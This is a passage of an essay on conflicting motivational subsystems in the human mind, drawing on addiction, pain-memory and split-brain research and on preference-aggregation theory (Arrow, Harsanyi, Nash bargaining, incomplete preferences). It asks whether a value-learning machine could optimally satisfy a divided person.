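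Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction combines these results with the finding that repeated drug use can make the dopamine system more reactive, sometimes for years. In vulnerable people, cues linked to the drug then trigger stronger "wanting", whether or not the drug still gives pleasure. This fits well with a ten-year study of drinkers, in which those who developed alcohol use disorder came to want alcohol more while their liking for it stayed high and stable. Craving also depends on the situation. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving during most of a long flight, then start to crave a cigarette as landing approaches. A machine that observed them only in mid-air would badly underestimate how much they will want to smoke.

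Asking people about their motives might not reveal them either. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they had tried the two equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. These people resemble the mathematician in Dai's model, whose sincere account of herself leaves out something that drives her behaviour.

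Liking does not count as a subsystem here, because it did not motivate the dopamine-depleted rats to act. "Wanting" is a better candidate. It influences action and seems to keep doing so when the usual route to an outcome is blocked, since people with addictions often have to find new ways to raise money, locate a dealer and negotiate a purchase. Robinson and Berridge use this flexibility to argue against theories that addiction is mainly habit. "Wanting" can also persist alongside a sincere desire to quit, so it seems to keep influencing action after the person has decided against the drug.

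However, Robinson and Berridge describe a compulsive urge as one that "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it". If there is only one mechanism of choice and it gives the drug too much weight, the division is between what moves the person and what the person judges best. Henden describes weakness of will similarly, without dividing the mind. *Addiction is Not a Natural Kind* describes the theory as one in which a brain system computes a drug's value improperly. A machine using this description might treat the urge as a mistake to correct for, whereas one that treated it as a subsystem's preference might try to satisfy it.

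The neuroscientist George Koob and his colleagues hold instead that people with addictions take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal and other distress. If so, much drug-taking would be an ordinary trade-off, in which relief now outweighs harm later. Robinson and Berridge agree that many people take drugs for relief, but reply that cocaine withdrawal can be fairly mild and that people relapse months or years after withdrawal has ended. Other critics argue that drug use in addiction is always a choice. Robinson and Berridge concede that users often resist temptation and respond to incentives and threats, but think few people could resist an unusually strong urge every time it came back.

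They are defending their own theory, which applies to fewer people than its fame might lead readers to expect. They note that 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, and that many heavy users in their twenties later stop by themselves. Imaging studies have found similar responses to cues in some compulsive gamblers and binge eaters, but these findings do not show that Ruth is addicted. The evidence that pursuit can separate from pleasure is still very good, because experimenters have produced the separation by changing dopamine, and human patients show the same pattern.

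### Pain and the memory of pain

Experiments also support Kahneman's division between an experiencing self and a remembering self, which Russell discusses. Kahneman distinguished experienced utility, which adds up how good or bad each moment feels, from remembered utility, which is how good or bad the whole episode seems afterwards. The two can rank a pair of episodes in opposite orders.

*Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes a 1993 experiment in which Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson, Charles Schreiber and Donald Redelmeier had 32 people put a hand in cold water twice. In one trial, the hand stayed in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. The other trial began the same way but lasted another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most participants still found painful, though less so. When participants later chose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the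 longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter trial and more.

One explanation is the peak-end rule. People judge a past episode mostly by its most intense moment and its end, and give little weight to its length. For example, suppose the cold hurts at level 8 for the first minute of both trials, then eases steadily to level 6 in the long one. The pain added up second by second is 480 for the short trial and 690 for the long one. But the average of peak and end is 8 for the short trial and 7 for the long one, so the long trial seems milder in memory. *From Experience to Memory* traces the rule to another 1993 experiment, in which people moved a slider to show how they felt during short film clips and rated each clip again afterwards. A combination of the most extreme moment and the final one best predicted the later rating.

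Participants may have chosen the long trial by mistake, rather than because a remembering self preferred it while an experiencing self preferred the short one. They may have wanted less pain but misremembered which trial had less, like the man who took a caffeine tablet because he wanted to sleep. An experimenter could check this by telling them beforehand that the long trial consisted of the short trial plus thirty more painful seconds. Anyone who then switched to the short trial would have had one preference all along and bad information about how to satisfy it.

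The cold-water participants may have made this mistake even though they remembered how long the trials lasted. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* notes that people keep some information about duration but do not use it when they evaluate the experience. People also neglect duration in decisions that involve no remembered pain. In an experiment in *The Hedonics of Debt*, people became much less willing to buy a car when larger monthly payments or a larger final payment raised its total cost, but a longer loan had no significant effect. They had given the loan's length little attention and little weight. Since these buyers were assessing an offer, they probably neglected duration as a shortcut in evaluation, and the cold-water participants may have used the same shortcut.

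Someone who understood all this might still choose the long trial because they expected to live with the memory for years. That choice would also reflect a single ranking, in which a better memory outweighs thirty more seconds of cold water. Doctors would make the same trade-off if they prolonged a procedure at a lower level of pain so that patients remembered it as less bad.

The experiment would have been better evidence of conflicting subsystems if participants had chosen the long trial and still thought it the right choice, yet kept pulling their hands out after sixty seconds. In the actual experiment, the experiencing self, if there is one, had no separate influence on the choice. The study shows that people's choices can poorly predict how much pain they will feel. A value-learning machine needs to account for this, but it can happen even when a person's preferences are perfectly coherent.

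### Patients with divided brains

The clearest physical division of a human mind comes from surgery. To relieve severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes cut the corpus callosum, a bundle of fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. According to *A little history goes a long way*, the neuroscientist Roger Sperry took an interest in the operation because patients seemed so ordinary afterwards. He began with cats and monkeys, cutting both the corpus callosum and the crossing of the optic nerves so that each eye sent information to only one hemisphere. He could then train an animal through one eye and test it through the other.

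Experimenters can flash a word or picture to one side of where a human patient is looking. What appears on the left reaches only the right hemisphere, which usually cannot speak but largely controls the left hand. In 1977, Joseph LeDoux, Donald Wilson and Michael Gazzaniga described P.S., a teenage boy whose right hemisphere, unusually, could read and spell. They asked him questions aloud but flashed the crucial words to his right hemisphere, and he answered by arranging letters with his left hand. When they asked this way what job he would like, he spelled out that he wanted to race cars. When they asked him to answer in speech, which his left hemisphere controlled, he said he wanted to be a draughtsman.

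Of the subjects in these experiments, P.S. comes closest to having two subsystems with different long-term goals. The two hemispheres would qualify if they ranked careers differently and each could act through its own hand. But the evidence for two rankings is a pair of short answers, and many teenagers find both jobs appealing and might name either on a given day. To establish two rankings, the experimenters would have needed to repeat the question over time and find that each hemisphere kept giving its original answer, preferably when doing so meant giving something up.

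In other patients, one movement works directly against another. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* describes patients who know what they want to wear while one hand reaches for something else. These patients experience the hand as an annoying limb that misbehaves, and do not report a second personality taking control. Their reports cannot settle whether the hand acts on separate preferences. A hemisphere that does not speak might have preferences that the patient cannot report, but the hand might also be carrying out a fragment of a movement that reflects no ranking of preferences.

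For decades, many scientists assumed that the operation also divides consciousness. According to *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), each hemisphere of a split-brain patient has its own private conscious experience. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged this view after testing two patients. Both could report the presence and location of an object on either side of their field of view, using speech or either hand. But they could not compare objects on opposite sides. Pinto's team concluded that the operation had divided perception but not consciousness.

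Other researchers disputed the explanation. One hemisphere may be able to control both arms to some extent, or may prompt the other through small movements of the head or eyes, so two separate minds could behave like one. In a 2020 joint review, *Split-Brain*, researchers with different views on the dispute agreed that the operation causes a broad breakdown of integration, from perception to attention, but that some processes, including the control of action, seem to remain unified. They also agreed that there was too little evidence to say whether such patients have one consciousness or two, and suggested that the answer might be somewhere in between.

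Newer work has not settled the disagreement. *Visual integration across fixation* reports two experiments from 2023 with a split-brain patient who no longer combined the two halves of the visual field automatically, and was unaware of this, but could still combine them deliberately. The paper presents this as evidence that automatic processing divides while the conscious mind stays whole. *Hemispheric disparity theory*, a 2026 theoretical paper, proposes nearly the opposite, that two conscious experiences are superimposed and only appear to be one, and that this apparent unity does not depend on the corpus callosum. The paper reinterprets existing evidence, so it offers a hypothesis to test rather than a new result.

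Value learning does not depend on which of them is right, since a subsystem need not be conscious. The unified control of action reported in *Split-Brain* is more relevant. It suggests that even after the operation, the hemispheres rarely pursue separate plans in daily life.

Inferences from these patients to people with intact brains are even weaker. Few people have had the surgery, and they had severe epilepsy, which may have changed how their brains developed. More importantly, the operation cuts the connection through which the hemispheres might otherwise resolve conflicts. If P.S. had two sets of ambitions, human brain tissue can support two sets at once, but tests after the operation could not determine whether the surgery revealed them or created them.

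### Why conflict might evolve

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues at Princeton (2022) used simulations to argue that a brain whose parts pull in different directions may have advantages. Their simulated agents had to keep four internal levels, such as those of food and water, close to a set point of 5. All four started at 0.5 and fell a little with every step. The agents moved around a grid in which each resource was concentrated in a different place, so an agent that stayed where one resource was plentiful would run short of the others.

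The researchers compared two designs with about the same number of adjustable parameters. The single agent had one neural network and received one reward, equal to the reduction in its total drive at each step:

D = √(Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|⁴),

where hᵢ is the current level of need i and hᵢ* is its set point. The fourth power makes severe shortages count heavily. An agent 4 units short of water and short of nothing else has a drive of 16, while an agent 2 units short of all four has a drive of 8. The modular agent had a separate network for each need, and each network received a reward only for its own. At every step, each network scored the possible moves, the agent added up the scores and usually made the move with the highest total. For this procedure the team cites a paper of 2003 that Russell wrote with Andrew Zimdars.

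The single agent learned to meet its needs reliably only after a long initial period of partly random moves, which the experimenters had to tune. The modular agent did as well or better with almost no random moves. Dulberg and colleagues explain that a move based on what the food network has learned can take the agent somewhere the water network would not have led it, so competing needs make the agent explore. The modular agent also coped better when, halfway through training, the experimenters suddenly fixed one of the four levels at 20, a value neither agent had met before. The single agent lost control of the other three levels without clearly recovering, while the modular agent kept them steady.

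The group's later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), found the same advantages in a wider range of environments and reported that modular agents coped well as the number of conflicting needs grew. It suggests that the principles behind these advantages may also explain why people have long described themselves as having "multiple selves". *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) briefly describes the paper's modules as independent sub-agents that compete when the agent selects an action.

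In the 2022 agents, this competition ends once the networks' scores are added. Suppose the food network scores a move east at 5 and a move west at 2, while the water network scores them at 1 and 6. The totals are 6 for east and 8 for west, so the agent goes west, and the food network has no further influence on that choice. The networks learn separately and rank moves differently, but they influence behaviour only through the sum, so they fail the condition that a subsystem must be more than an input to a single evaluator. The simulations suggest why evolution might keep needs separate while animals learn. They don't explain why a need would keep influencing behaviour after it has been outweighed, which is what makes Ruth's evenings difficult.

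A simulation also can't establish what evolution did. The 2022 agents operated in a small grid where resources never ran out, and they were compared with only one standard type of learning algorithm. A better single learner might perform as well as they did.

There is independent reason to think that mammals have several motivational systems. In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) suggest that AI researchers start from such systems when modelling human values, and draw on a list of seven by the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp and the psychotherapist Lucy Biven. But different systems can have compatible goals. Sarma and Hay imagine two friends choosing a restaurant. One asks for Indian food and the other for Italian, but if the first mainly wants something spicy and the second mainly wants noodles, a Thai restaurant will suit both. Similarly, two drives within one person may seem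 to conflict only because the person has not thought of an option that would satisfy both.

### How much division is established

It is well established that several partly separate systems contribute to human choices. Imaging studies consistently support this, even when their findings differ on what each region does. But separate systems are compatible with a single ranking, so this finding is not a problem for Russell's assistance game.

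There is also strong evidence that what motivates people can differ from what they enjoy, and good evidence from addiction that it can differ from what they sincerely say they want. These differences are enough to mislead a machine that learns only from behaviour. Whether they amount to two sets of preferences depends on whether we count a strong urge as a preference or as an error in acting on one, which more dopamine measurements will not settle.

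It is still uncertain whether ordinary temptation involves two rankings at once. Studies of immediate and delayed rewards tend to support a shared value signal, perhaps with a special response to immediacy. The more modest claim that Ruth's judgment and motivation rank bedtime differently for an hour is plausible and fits her behaviour well, but nobody has confirmed it by studying the brain.

The evidence is weakest for the idea that an intact mind contains several lasting agents, each with its own ambitions. P.S. is the most suggestive case, but surgery had separated his hemispheres. A machine that modelled Ruth as a fixed group of such agents would be going far beyond the evidence, though these experiments also do not establish that she has exactly one utility function.

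## When conflicting subsystems leave no best outcome

Even if Ruth has several subsystems that rank outcomes differently, one outcome may still be best for her as a whole. Three friends who disagree about where to eat can sometimes agree that one restaurant suits the group best. So the claim that no machine can satisfy a divided person optimally needs a separate argument, which is easier to examine with a bigger decision than bedtime.

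Suppose Ruth can stay in her present job (A), take a job abroad (B) or join her family's firm (C). Suppose also that three of her subsystems rank these lives, and call them comfort, ambition and loyalty. Brain research gives little reason to think that anybody contains exactly these three, so they are only an assumption here. Each has its own utility function, scaled so that its worst life gets 0 and its best gets 10:

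| | A: present job | B: job abroad | C: family firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Ambition | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Loyalty | 6 | 0 | 10 |

### The argument and its premises

The argument against optimal satisfaction has four premises:

1. Ruth's subsystems rank the three lives incompatibly, and no life comes first for all of them.
2. A machine can satisfy Ruth optimally only if some life is best in a single ranking that belongs to Ruth as a whole.
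3. Only an aggregation rule, meaning a procedure that turns the preferences of several subsystems into one ranking or one choice, could produce such a ranking, and different reasonable rules put different lives first.
4. Nothing about Ruth makes one of these rules the right one.

So no life is best for Ruth. A machine could have every number in the table and still be unable to satisfy her optimally. Russell's robot is in a better position because its uncertainty is about a reward function that exists and that it can learn more about.

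The table guarantees that Ruth's subsystems conflict, but real conflicts are often easier to resolve. In Sarma and Hay's example, one friend asked for Indian food and the other for Italian, but both were happy with Thai. If Ruth's employer opened an office near her parents and asked her to run it, all three subsystems might rank that life first. A capable machine might find many such options that Ruth has never considered. It could not always succeed, though, because time and money are limited, and Ruth cannot sleep during an hour she spends watching videos in bed.

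One might also question whether a person needs a single ranking. Levi (1982) discusses the economist James Buchanan's objection that expecting a group to rank its options like a rational individual treats the group as an organism. Unlike a group, Ruth is an organism, and she has to choose because she can live only one of the three lives. But she can choose without a ranking. A family buying one car has to choose a colour, even if the family as a whole has no ranking of colours. If Ruth is like the family, Buchanan's objection supports the argument, since she would then have no overall ranking for a machine to satisfy.

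The argument therefore depends mostly on whether reasonable aggregation rules really disagree, and on whether any fact about a person could determine which rule to use.

### Voting within one head

A majority vote is perhaps the simplest rule. Comfort and loyalty rank the present job above the job abroad, so A beats B. Comfort and ambition rank the job abroad above the family firm, so B beats C. But ambition and loyalty rank the family firm above the present job, so C beats A. Whichever life Ruth chooses, two of her three subsystems rank a different life higher.

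*Arrow's Theorem* (2014), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, introduces its subject with three voters whose rankings follow this pattern, now known as the paradox of voting. The Marquis de Condorcet described it in 1785. One person's preferences can form a similar cycle. In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Seventeen had cyclic preferences, as if they always preferred whichever partner was ahead on two of the three counts.

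Perhaps a better rule would avoid the cycle. The economist Kenneth Arrow looked for one in 1951 by listing what a good rule should do:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every individual strictly prefers one option to another, the resulting ranking puts that option higher.
- No individual is a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail whatever the others want.
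- The order of any two options depends only on how the individuals rank those two, and not on where they put a third.

Arrow proved that no rule can do all of this for a finite group of two or more individuals ranking at least three options. If we let the ranking of two options depend on how individuals rank a third, we can use the Borda count, for example, which in Ruth's case awards two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. It produces no cycle, but all three lives get three points, so it doesn't help her choose between them.

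Arrow's theorem seems to support the argument, but it concerns rules that must work for every possible combination of rankings, and Ruth has only one combination. Several philosophers have discussed whether the theorem applies within one person. Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, examines the common assumption that individual choice is much easier to theorise about than collective choice. That assumption looks less plausible if an individual has to combine several rankings, as a committee does.

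In 1985, the philosopher Susan Hurley argued that this difference matters when the rankings come from a person's values. How two actions compare in kindness depends on what the actions are, so we cannot keep the actions fixed and freely change their ranking by kindness. Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, makes a similar point about choosing between scientific theories by simplicity and fit with the data. Seven theories have 47,293 possible rankings, counting ties, so two criteria could in principle combine in more than 2.2 billion ways. In Morreau's model, at most 511 combinations can occur, partly because new data may change how well a theory fits but not how simple it is.

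This objection is weaker for appetites than for values. Kindness could not have ranked the same two actions in the opposite order, but a person's appetite for company or adventure might well have been different. Morreau also proves a version of Arrow's theorem that requires only enough variety in how the criteria rank different options, rather than every combination of rankings over the same options. Ruth will face thousands of decisions in her life, and her subsystems' rankings may vary enough across them to meet that requirement.

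The theorem is a bigger problem for the designers of a value-learning machine than for Ruth. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Arrow was looking for a procedure that people could adopt before anyone knew what their preferences were. Designers are in this position because they have to write the machine's rule before they know the preferences of Ruth or anyone else. Arrow showed that no rule based only on rankings can meet all five conditions. He did not show that Ruth has no best life, and designers can also use information about how strong her preferences are.

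### Adding up utilities

Arrow deliberately left out the strength of preferences because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to somebody else's. In Ruth's case, all the magnitudes are in the same mind, so adding them seems more reasonable.

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that supports adding. Applied to Ruth, it assumes that each subsystem's preferences over gambles meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and that Ruth's preferences as a whole do too. It also assumes that Ruth is indifferent between two gambles whenever all her subsystems are. Her own utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs, apart from an arbitrary constant:

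U = w₁ × comfort + w₂ × ambition + w₃ × loyalty.

If we add that Ruth prefers whatever all her subsystems prefer, we can take the weights to be positive. A weighted sum never produces a cycle, because each life gets a single number. But the best life depends on the weights:

| Weights | A | B | C | Best life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 16 | 15 | 14 | Present job |
| Ambition doubled | 16 | 25 | 18 | Job abroad |
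| Loyalty doubled | 22 | 15 | 24 | Family firm |

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine what the weights should be. It also assumes that Ruth as a whole has complete preferences, which is part of what is in dispute. Someone who doubts that she has an overall ranking can accept the proof and reject this assumption.

Equal weights are not neutral, because a utility function has no natural unit. We could write ambition's numbers as 0, 20 and 8 without changing any of its preferences, and the job abroad would then come first under equal weights. The result also depends on how we count subsystems. If comfort were two subsystems with the same preferences, one for physical ease and one for familiar surroundings, the present job would lead with 26, against 20 and 14.

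We could try to make the scales comparable by giving every subsystem the same range, from 0 for its worst outcome to 10 for its best. The table already does this for the three lives. But suppose Ruth realises that she could also sue her parents over a loan (D). Loyalty gives this −10 on the old scale, while comfort and ambition give it 0. Rescaling loyalty to run from 0 to 10 changes its scores for A, B and C to 8, 5 and 10. The totals are now 18, 20 and 14, so the job abroad comes first. It seems absurd for Ruth to emigrate because she thought of a lawsuit that none of her subsystems favours.

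Another possibility is to weight each subsystem by its influence on what Ruth does. An observer could in principle measure this influence, but it can change for reasons that seem irrelevant to what is good for her. For example, a drug that gives a Parkinson's patient an urge to gamble would, under this weighting, make gambling more important as well as harder to resist.

Perhaps Ruth's brain has already fixed the weights, as the one-valuation-system hypothesis implies. But if her comfort, ambition and loyalty are only inputs to one ranking, she isn't divided in the relevant sense. If the subsystems instead keep influencing her after the brain has combined their rankings, it remains an open question whether the combined verdict has authority over them. If the verdict or one of the subsystems does have such authority, there could be a best life for Ruth after all.

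Without that kind of authority, it is hard to see what would make one set of weights correct. Ruth could imagine each life, compare them, and decide how much each consideration matters to her. But she might decide differently on the day her father falls ill than on the day a rival gets promoted. A machine could average the two results, but it would then need a weight for each day.

### Different beliefs

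Weighted sums have another problem if subsystems disagree about facts as well as about what is desirable. Nishant Desai, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell studied the equivalent problem for a machine that serves two people in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018). An outcome or plan is Pareto-optimal if no available alternative is better for one party without being worse for another. Desai, Critch and Russell found that when the two people have different beliefs, a Pareto-optimal plan generally cannot keep their weights fixed and has to give more weight over time to the person whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes.

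Ruth's case shows why. Suppose that in a year she will choose between her present job and the job abroad. Her ambitious side is 90 per cent confident that her industry will boom by then, while her comfort-loving side thinks the chance is only 10 per cent. Assume that a boom would make neither life better nor worse. Ruth could plan to go abroad if the boom comes and stay if it doesn't. By ambition's forecast, this plan is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to ambition. By comfort's forecast, it is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5 to comfort.

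A plan that ignores the boom cannot do as well. To be worth 9 to ambition, it would have to give Ruth a 90 per cent chance of going abroad, and it would then be worth only 5.5 to comfort. The subsystems do better by betting on their different forecasts. If both started with a weight of 1, Desai, Critch and Russell's rule would multiply each weight by the probability that the subsystem gave to what happened. After a boom, the weights would be 0.9 for ambition and 0.1 for comfort, so Ruth should go abroad. Without a boom, the weights would be reversed, so she should stay.

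A machine that learned Ruth's weights this year could therefore be wrong about them next year, even if none of her subsystems wanted anything different. It is unclear how much this matters for real people. Davidson's overlapping divisions of the mind can share most of their beliefs, and subsystems that share all of them can keep fixed weights. But people seem to make different forecasts in different moods. Someone who signs up for a marathon in a burst of enthusiasm may expect to enjoy the training far more than they would expect to on a wet morning in February.

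### Bargaining and the cost of disagreement

We could avoid choosing units by treating the decision as a negotiation. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for two people bargaining over an agreement, and it extends to three. For each possible agreement, we calculate how much each party gains over its fallback, which is what it gets if they fail to agree, and multiply the gains. The best agreement has the largest product. Changing one party's units so that its numbers double also doubles every product, so the ranking stays the same.

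For Ruth, failing to agree might mean months of indecision. She applies for jobs abroad and withdraws, does her present job badly and avoids her family. Suppose this is worth −10 to each subsystem. The present job then gives gains of 20, 10 and 16, whose product is 3,200. But suppose ambition could make something of the months of indecision, perhaps because Ruth would use them to build up a small business of her own. If that raises ambition's fallback to −1, the result changes:

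| Fallbacks | A | B | C | Best life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 for each subsystem | 3,200 | 3,000 | 2,800 | Present job |
| −1 for ambition, −10 for the others | 320 | 1,650 | 1,000 | Job abroad |

None of the three lives has become better or worse for any subsystem. Ambition does better only because it now has less to lose if the subsystems fail to agree. Bargaining between trade unions and employers often works this way, but it seems an odd reason for a job abroad to be best for Ruth. Judging what is best for her this way would also let a machine steer her indirectly. An assistant that helped her with the small business would change which life the bargaining favoured, even if it never mentioned the job abroad.

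Nash's theory also allows the parties to agree on a gamble. With fallbacks of −10, drawing lots among the three lives gives a product of about 3,373, higher than any single life gives. Ruth might find it strange to let a lottery decide her career. If she refuses, Nash bargaining can still rank the three lives, but the theorem that justifies it no longer applies in its usual form.

In *Towards a Scale-Free Theory of Intelligent Agency* (2025), Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, centres his account of agents on bargaining. He describes what he calls coalitional agency, in which an agent consists of smaller agents with their own goals, and those agents may consist of still smaller ones. Ngo thinks a weighted sum of the members' preferences is a poor way to hold such a coalition together, partly because each member could gain by misrepresenting what it wants. In Ruth's case, the family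 firm would come first if loyalty could present its preferences as twice as strong as they are. Ngo therefore looks for procedures that give members no reason to misrepresent their goals.

That requirement is hard to meet. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if at least three outcomes can win, every voting rule that involves no chance and has no dictator sometimes lets a voter get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Many mental subsystems are probably too simple to misreport anything strategically. But an urge can become more insistent when insistence has worked before, and that might have much the same effect. Ngo offers a research direction and doesn't identify one bargaining procedure that every mind should use. His account therefore helps explain how a divided agent could function, but it doesn't show that one outcome is best for that agent.

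### Leaving some lives unranked

Every rule so far is meant to identify the best of Ruth's lives. The unanimity ranking instead puts one outcome above another only when every subsystem does. It ranks none of A, B and C above another, because the subsystems disagree about every pair. But suppose Ruth's employer offered to keep her on at lower pay (A−), which is worth 8 to comfort, −1 to ambition and 5 to loyalty. All three subsystems rank A above A−, so the unanimity ranking does too.

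This gives Ruth incomplete preferences, which differ from indifference. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, explains how to tell them apart. Somebody who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gains a dollar. But a person who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose if we add a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. Similarly, a small pay rise in Ruth's present job (A+) might be worth 11 to comfort, 1 to ambition and 7 to loyalty. The rise would improve the job for every subsystem, but ambition would still rank the job abroad higher.

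There is evidence that people have such gaps. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, cite two experimental papers that found incomplete preferences, and conclude that a utility function can only approximate what people prefer. They give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democratic country, where they face a serious risk of poverty, and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may judge each country by several values and have no common measure for them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that machines could represent such preferences with several numbers per outcome instead of one. Our table for Ruth is a small example. Gaps can also have a simpler cause, since people who know very little about two lives may be unable to rank them until they learn more.

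*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) connects incomplete preferences with subsystems. Wentworth imagines a committee that changes its pizza topping only if every member agrees. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so they keep whichever of the two they already have. He argues that committees that require unanimity can represent any acyclic preferences over finitely many options. He suggests that people behave roughly like such committees, and bets that an AI able to read preferences from a complete map of someone's brain would find several optimisers negotiating with each other rather than a single one.

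A committee like this inside Ruth would keep her in whatever life she already had. Comfort blocks both moves if she starts in her present job, but loyalty would have kept her in the family firm if she had joined it at twenty. A machine that inferred from her staying that she had found her best life would reach opposite conclusions in the two cases. It could not even tell from her behaviour how many subsystems she had, because two subsystems that ranked the lives in opposite orders would leave the same pairs unranked as her three do.

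Wentworth's committee model does not fit Ruth's evenings, when she watches videos although part of her wants to sleep, because no subsystem seems able to block anything then. The model fits decisions that need sustained effort, such as emigrating, better because a subsystem can often prevent them by making Ruth delay.

### Whether traders could exploit Ruth

One traditional reason to insist on a single ranking is that people without one may lose money. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) examines arguments of this type, which are meant to show that anyone who breaks a supposed rule of rationality could be led to pay for something they could have kept for free, even if they knew all the choices ahead.

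If Ruth followed majority votes among her subsystems, she would be easy to exploit. A recruiter could charge her $100 for each of three moves: from her present job to the family firm, from there to the job abroad, and then back to her present job. Two of her three subsystems would favour each move, as long as the fees were too small to change any ranking. She would end up back in her present job, $300 poorer, and the recruiter could repeat the cycle.

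The danger is less clear if Ruth uses the unanimity ranking. She might leave her present job for the one abroad, since neither ranks above the other. She might then accept an offer to return to her old job at lower pay, since the job abroad doesn't rank above that either. She would have exchanged A for A−, which is worse for all her subsystems. But her preferences don't require her to accept both offers. Thornley recommends avoiding this loss by never choosing an option worse than one you have already turned down. Ruth can go abroad and then refuse the pay cut, because she remembers giving up the same job at full pay.

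Thornley shows that the policy never requires people to act against their preferences, as long as their strict preferences are transitive, they know which offers are coming, and they can think ahead. Doody's *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* nevertheless describes agents with incomplete preferences as already vulnerable to money pumps. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because incomplete preferences only permit the losing sequence of trades. Someone who chooses arbitrarily at every step may make those trades, but someone who follows Thornley's policy will not.

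Real divided people may not be able to follow this policy, because it requires them to remember earlier offers and have enough self-control to act on that memory. A company could sell Ruth an app that blocks videos at nine in the evening, then sell her a code to unblock them at eleven. She would pay twice for an evening of videos she could have had for nothing. She is vulnerable because her behaviour changes during the evening, and she would remain so even if she knew what the company was doing. Incomplete preferences therefore don't have to make a person exploitable, but Ruth is exploitable on her worse evenings.

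### Contracts between subsystems

Wentworth later withdrew part of his argument after Nate Soares, another alignment researcher, persuaded him that a committee whose members can veto changes misses opportunities, even if nobody can cheat it. He and David Lorell make this case in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Suppose Ruth could get the pay rise in her present job only by first accepting the job abroad and then letting her employer win her back. Every subsystem would gain, but if comfort vetoes the first step without considering what follows, she will never get the rise.

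Wentworth and Lorell's own example has two people, John and David, sharing a pizza. At three points, somebody offers to replace their pizza with a randomly chosen one, and they accept only if both prefer the new topping. Their utilities are:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom, John vetoes a swap to anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David vetoes a swap to pepperoni. They could sign a contract in which each gives up his veto, which would make their joint ranking complete: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. The contract might still be bad for one of them if one kind of swap came up much more often than the other. So Wentworth and Lorell let chance decide whether each veto disappears, with probabilities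 that leave the overall chance of anchovy unchanged.

For example, suppose that without a contract John and David would end up with mushroom 30 per cent of the time, anchovy 30 per cent and pepperoni 20 per cent. The contract might move ten percentage points from mushroom to anchovy and ten from anchovy to pepperoni, leaving mushroom at 20 per cent and the other two at 30 per cent each. John and David would each gain 0.1 in expected utility. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that subsystems with vetoes have an incentive to make contracts like this until they act as one agent with one utility function.

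If the argument is right, a divided person might tend to become undivided. But the post itself lists several gaps in the argument. It assumes that John and David agree about which offers are likely, and that they plan carefully when they write the contract but ignore the future when they trade. Bargaining over the contract could also break down, as it does when Ruth locks her phone away and then searches for the key.

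In the comments, Thornley replies that the committee doesn't need a contract, because it can use a better rule for choosing. Under what he calls the Caprice Rule, an agent never makes a sequence of trades if another available one is at least as good by all its utility functions and better by at least one. Otherwise it may choose arbitrarily. Ruth would then go abroad to get the pay rise, and she would still have no preference between her present job at its old pay and the job abroad. Wentworth answers that this works only if she knows in advance that her employer will try to win her back, and real people often don't know which offers are coming.

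Thornley's answer covers people who don't think ahead at all. If Ruth never realises that the rise was available, missing it gives her no reason to change her preferences, just as she would have no reason to change them after failing to buy a winning lottery ticket. The answer is less convincing for someone who thinks ahead but is uncertain. Ruth may know that employers often make counter-offers but not know whether hers will. She might then do better with a standing arrangement between her subsystems than with separate vetoes. Thornley also concedes that an agent with preferential gaps may have no particular reason to keep them.

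The most important gap for optimal satisfaction is that many contracts could complete the same preferences. Wentworth and Lorell say they have not established which completion a system with many gaps in its preferences would reach, and they describe the remaining question as a bargaining problem. One contract among Ruth's subsystems might rank her present job first, while another might rank the family firm first. Neither ranking is hers until her subsystems reach an agreement. She may well have a best life after that, but a machine could not have discovered it beforehand by studying her more closely. If the machine helped arrange the agreement, it would have partly created the ranking it then tried to satisfy.

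### Better and worse without a best

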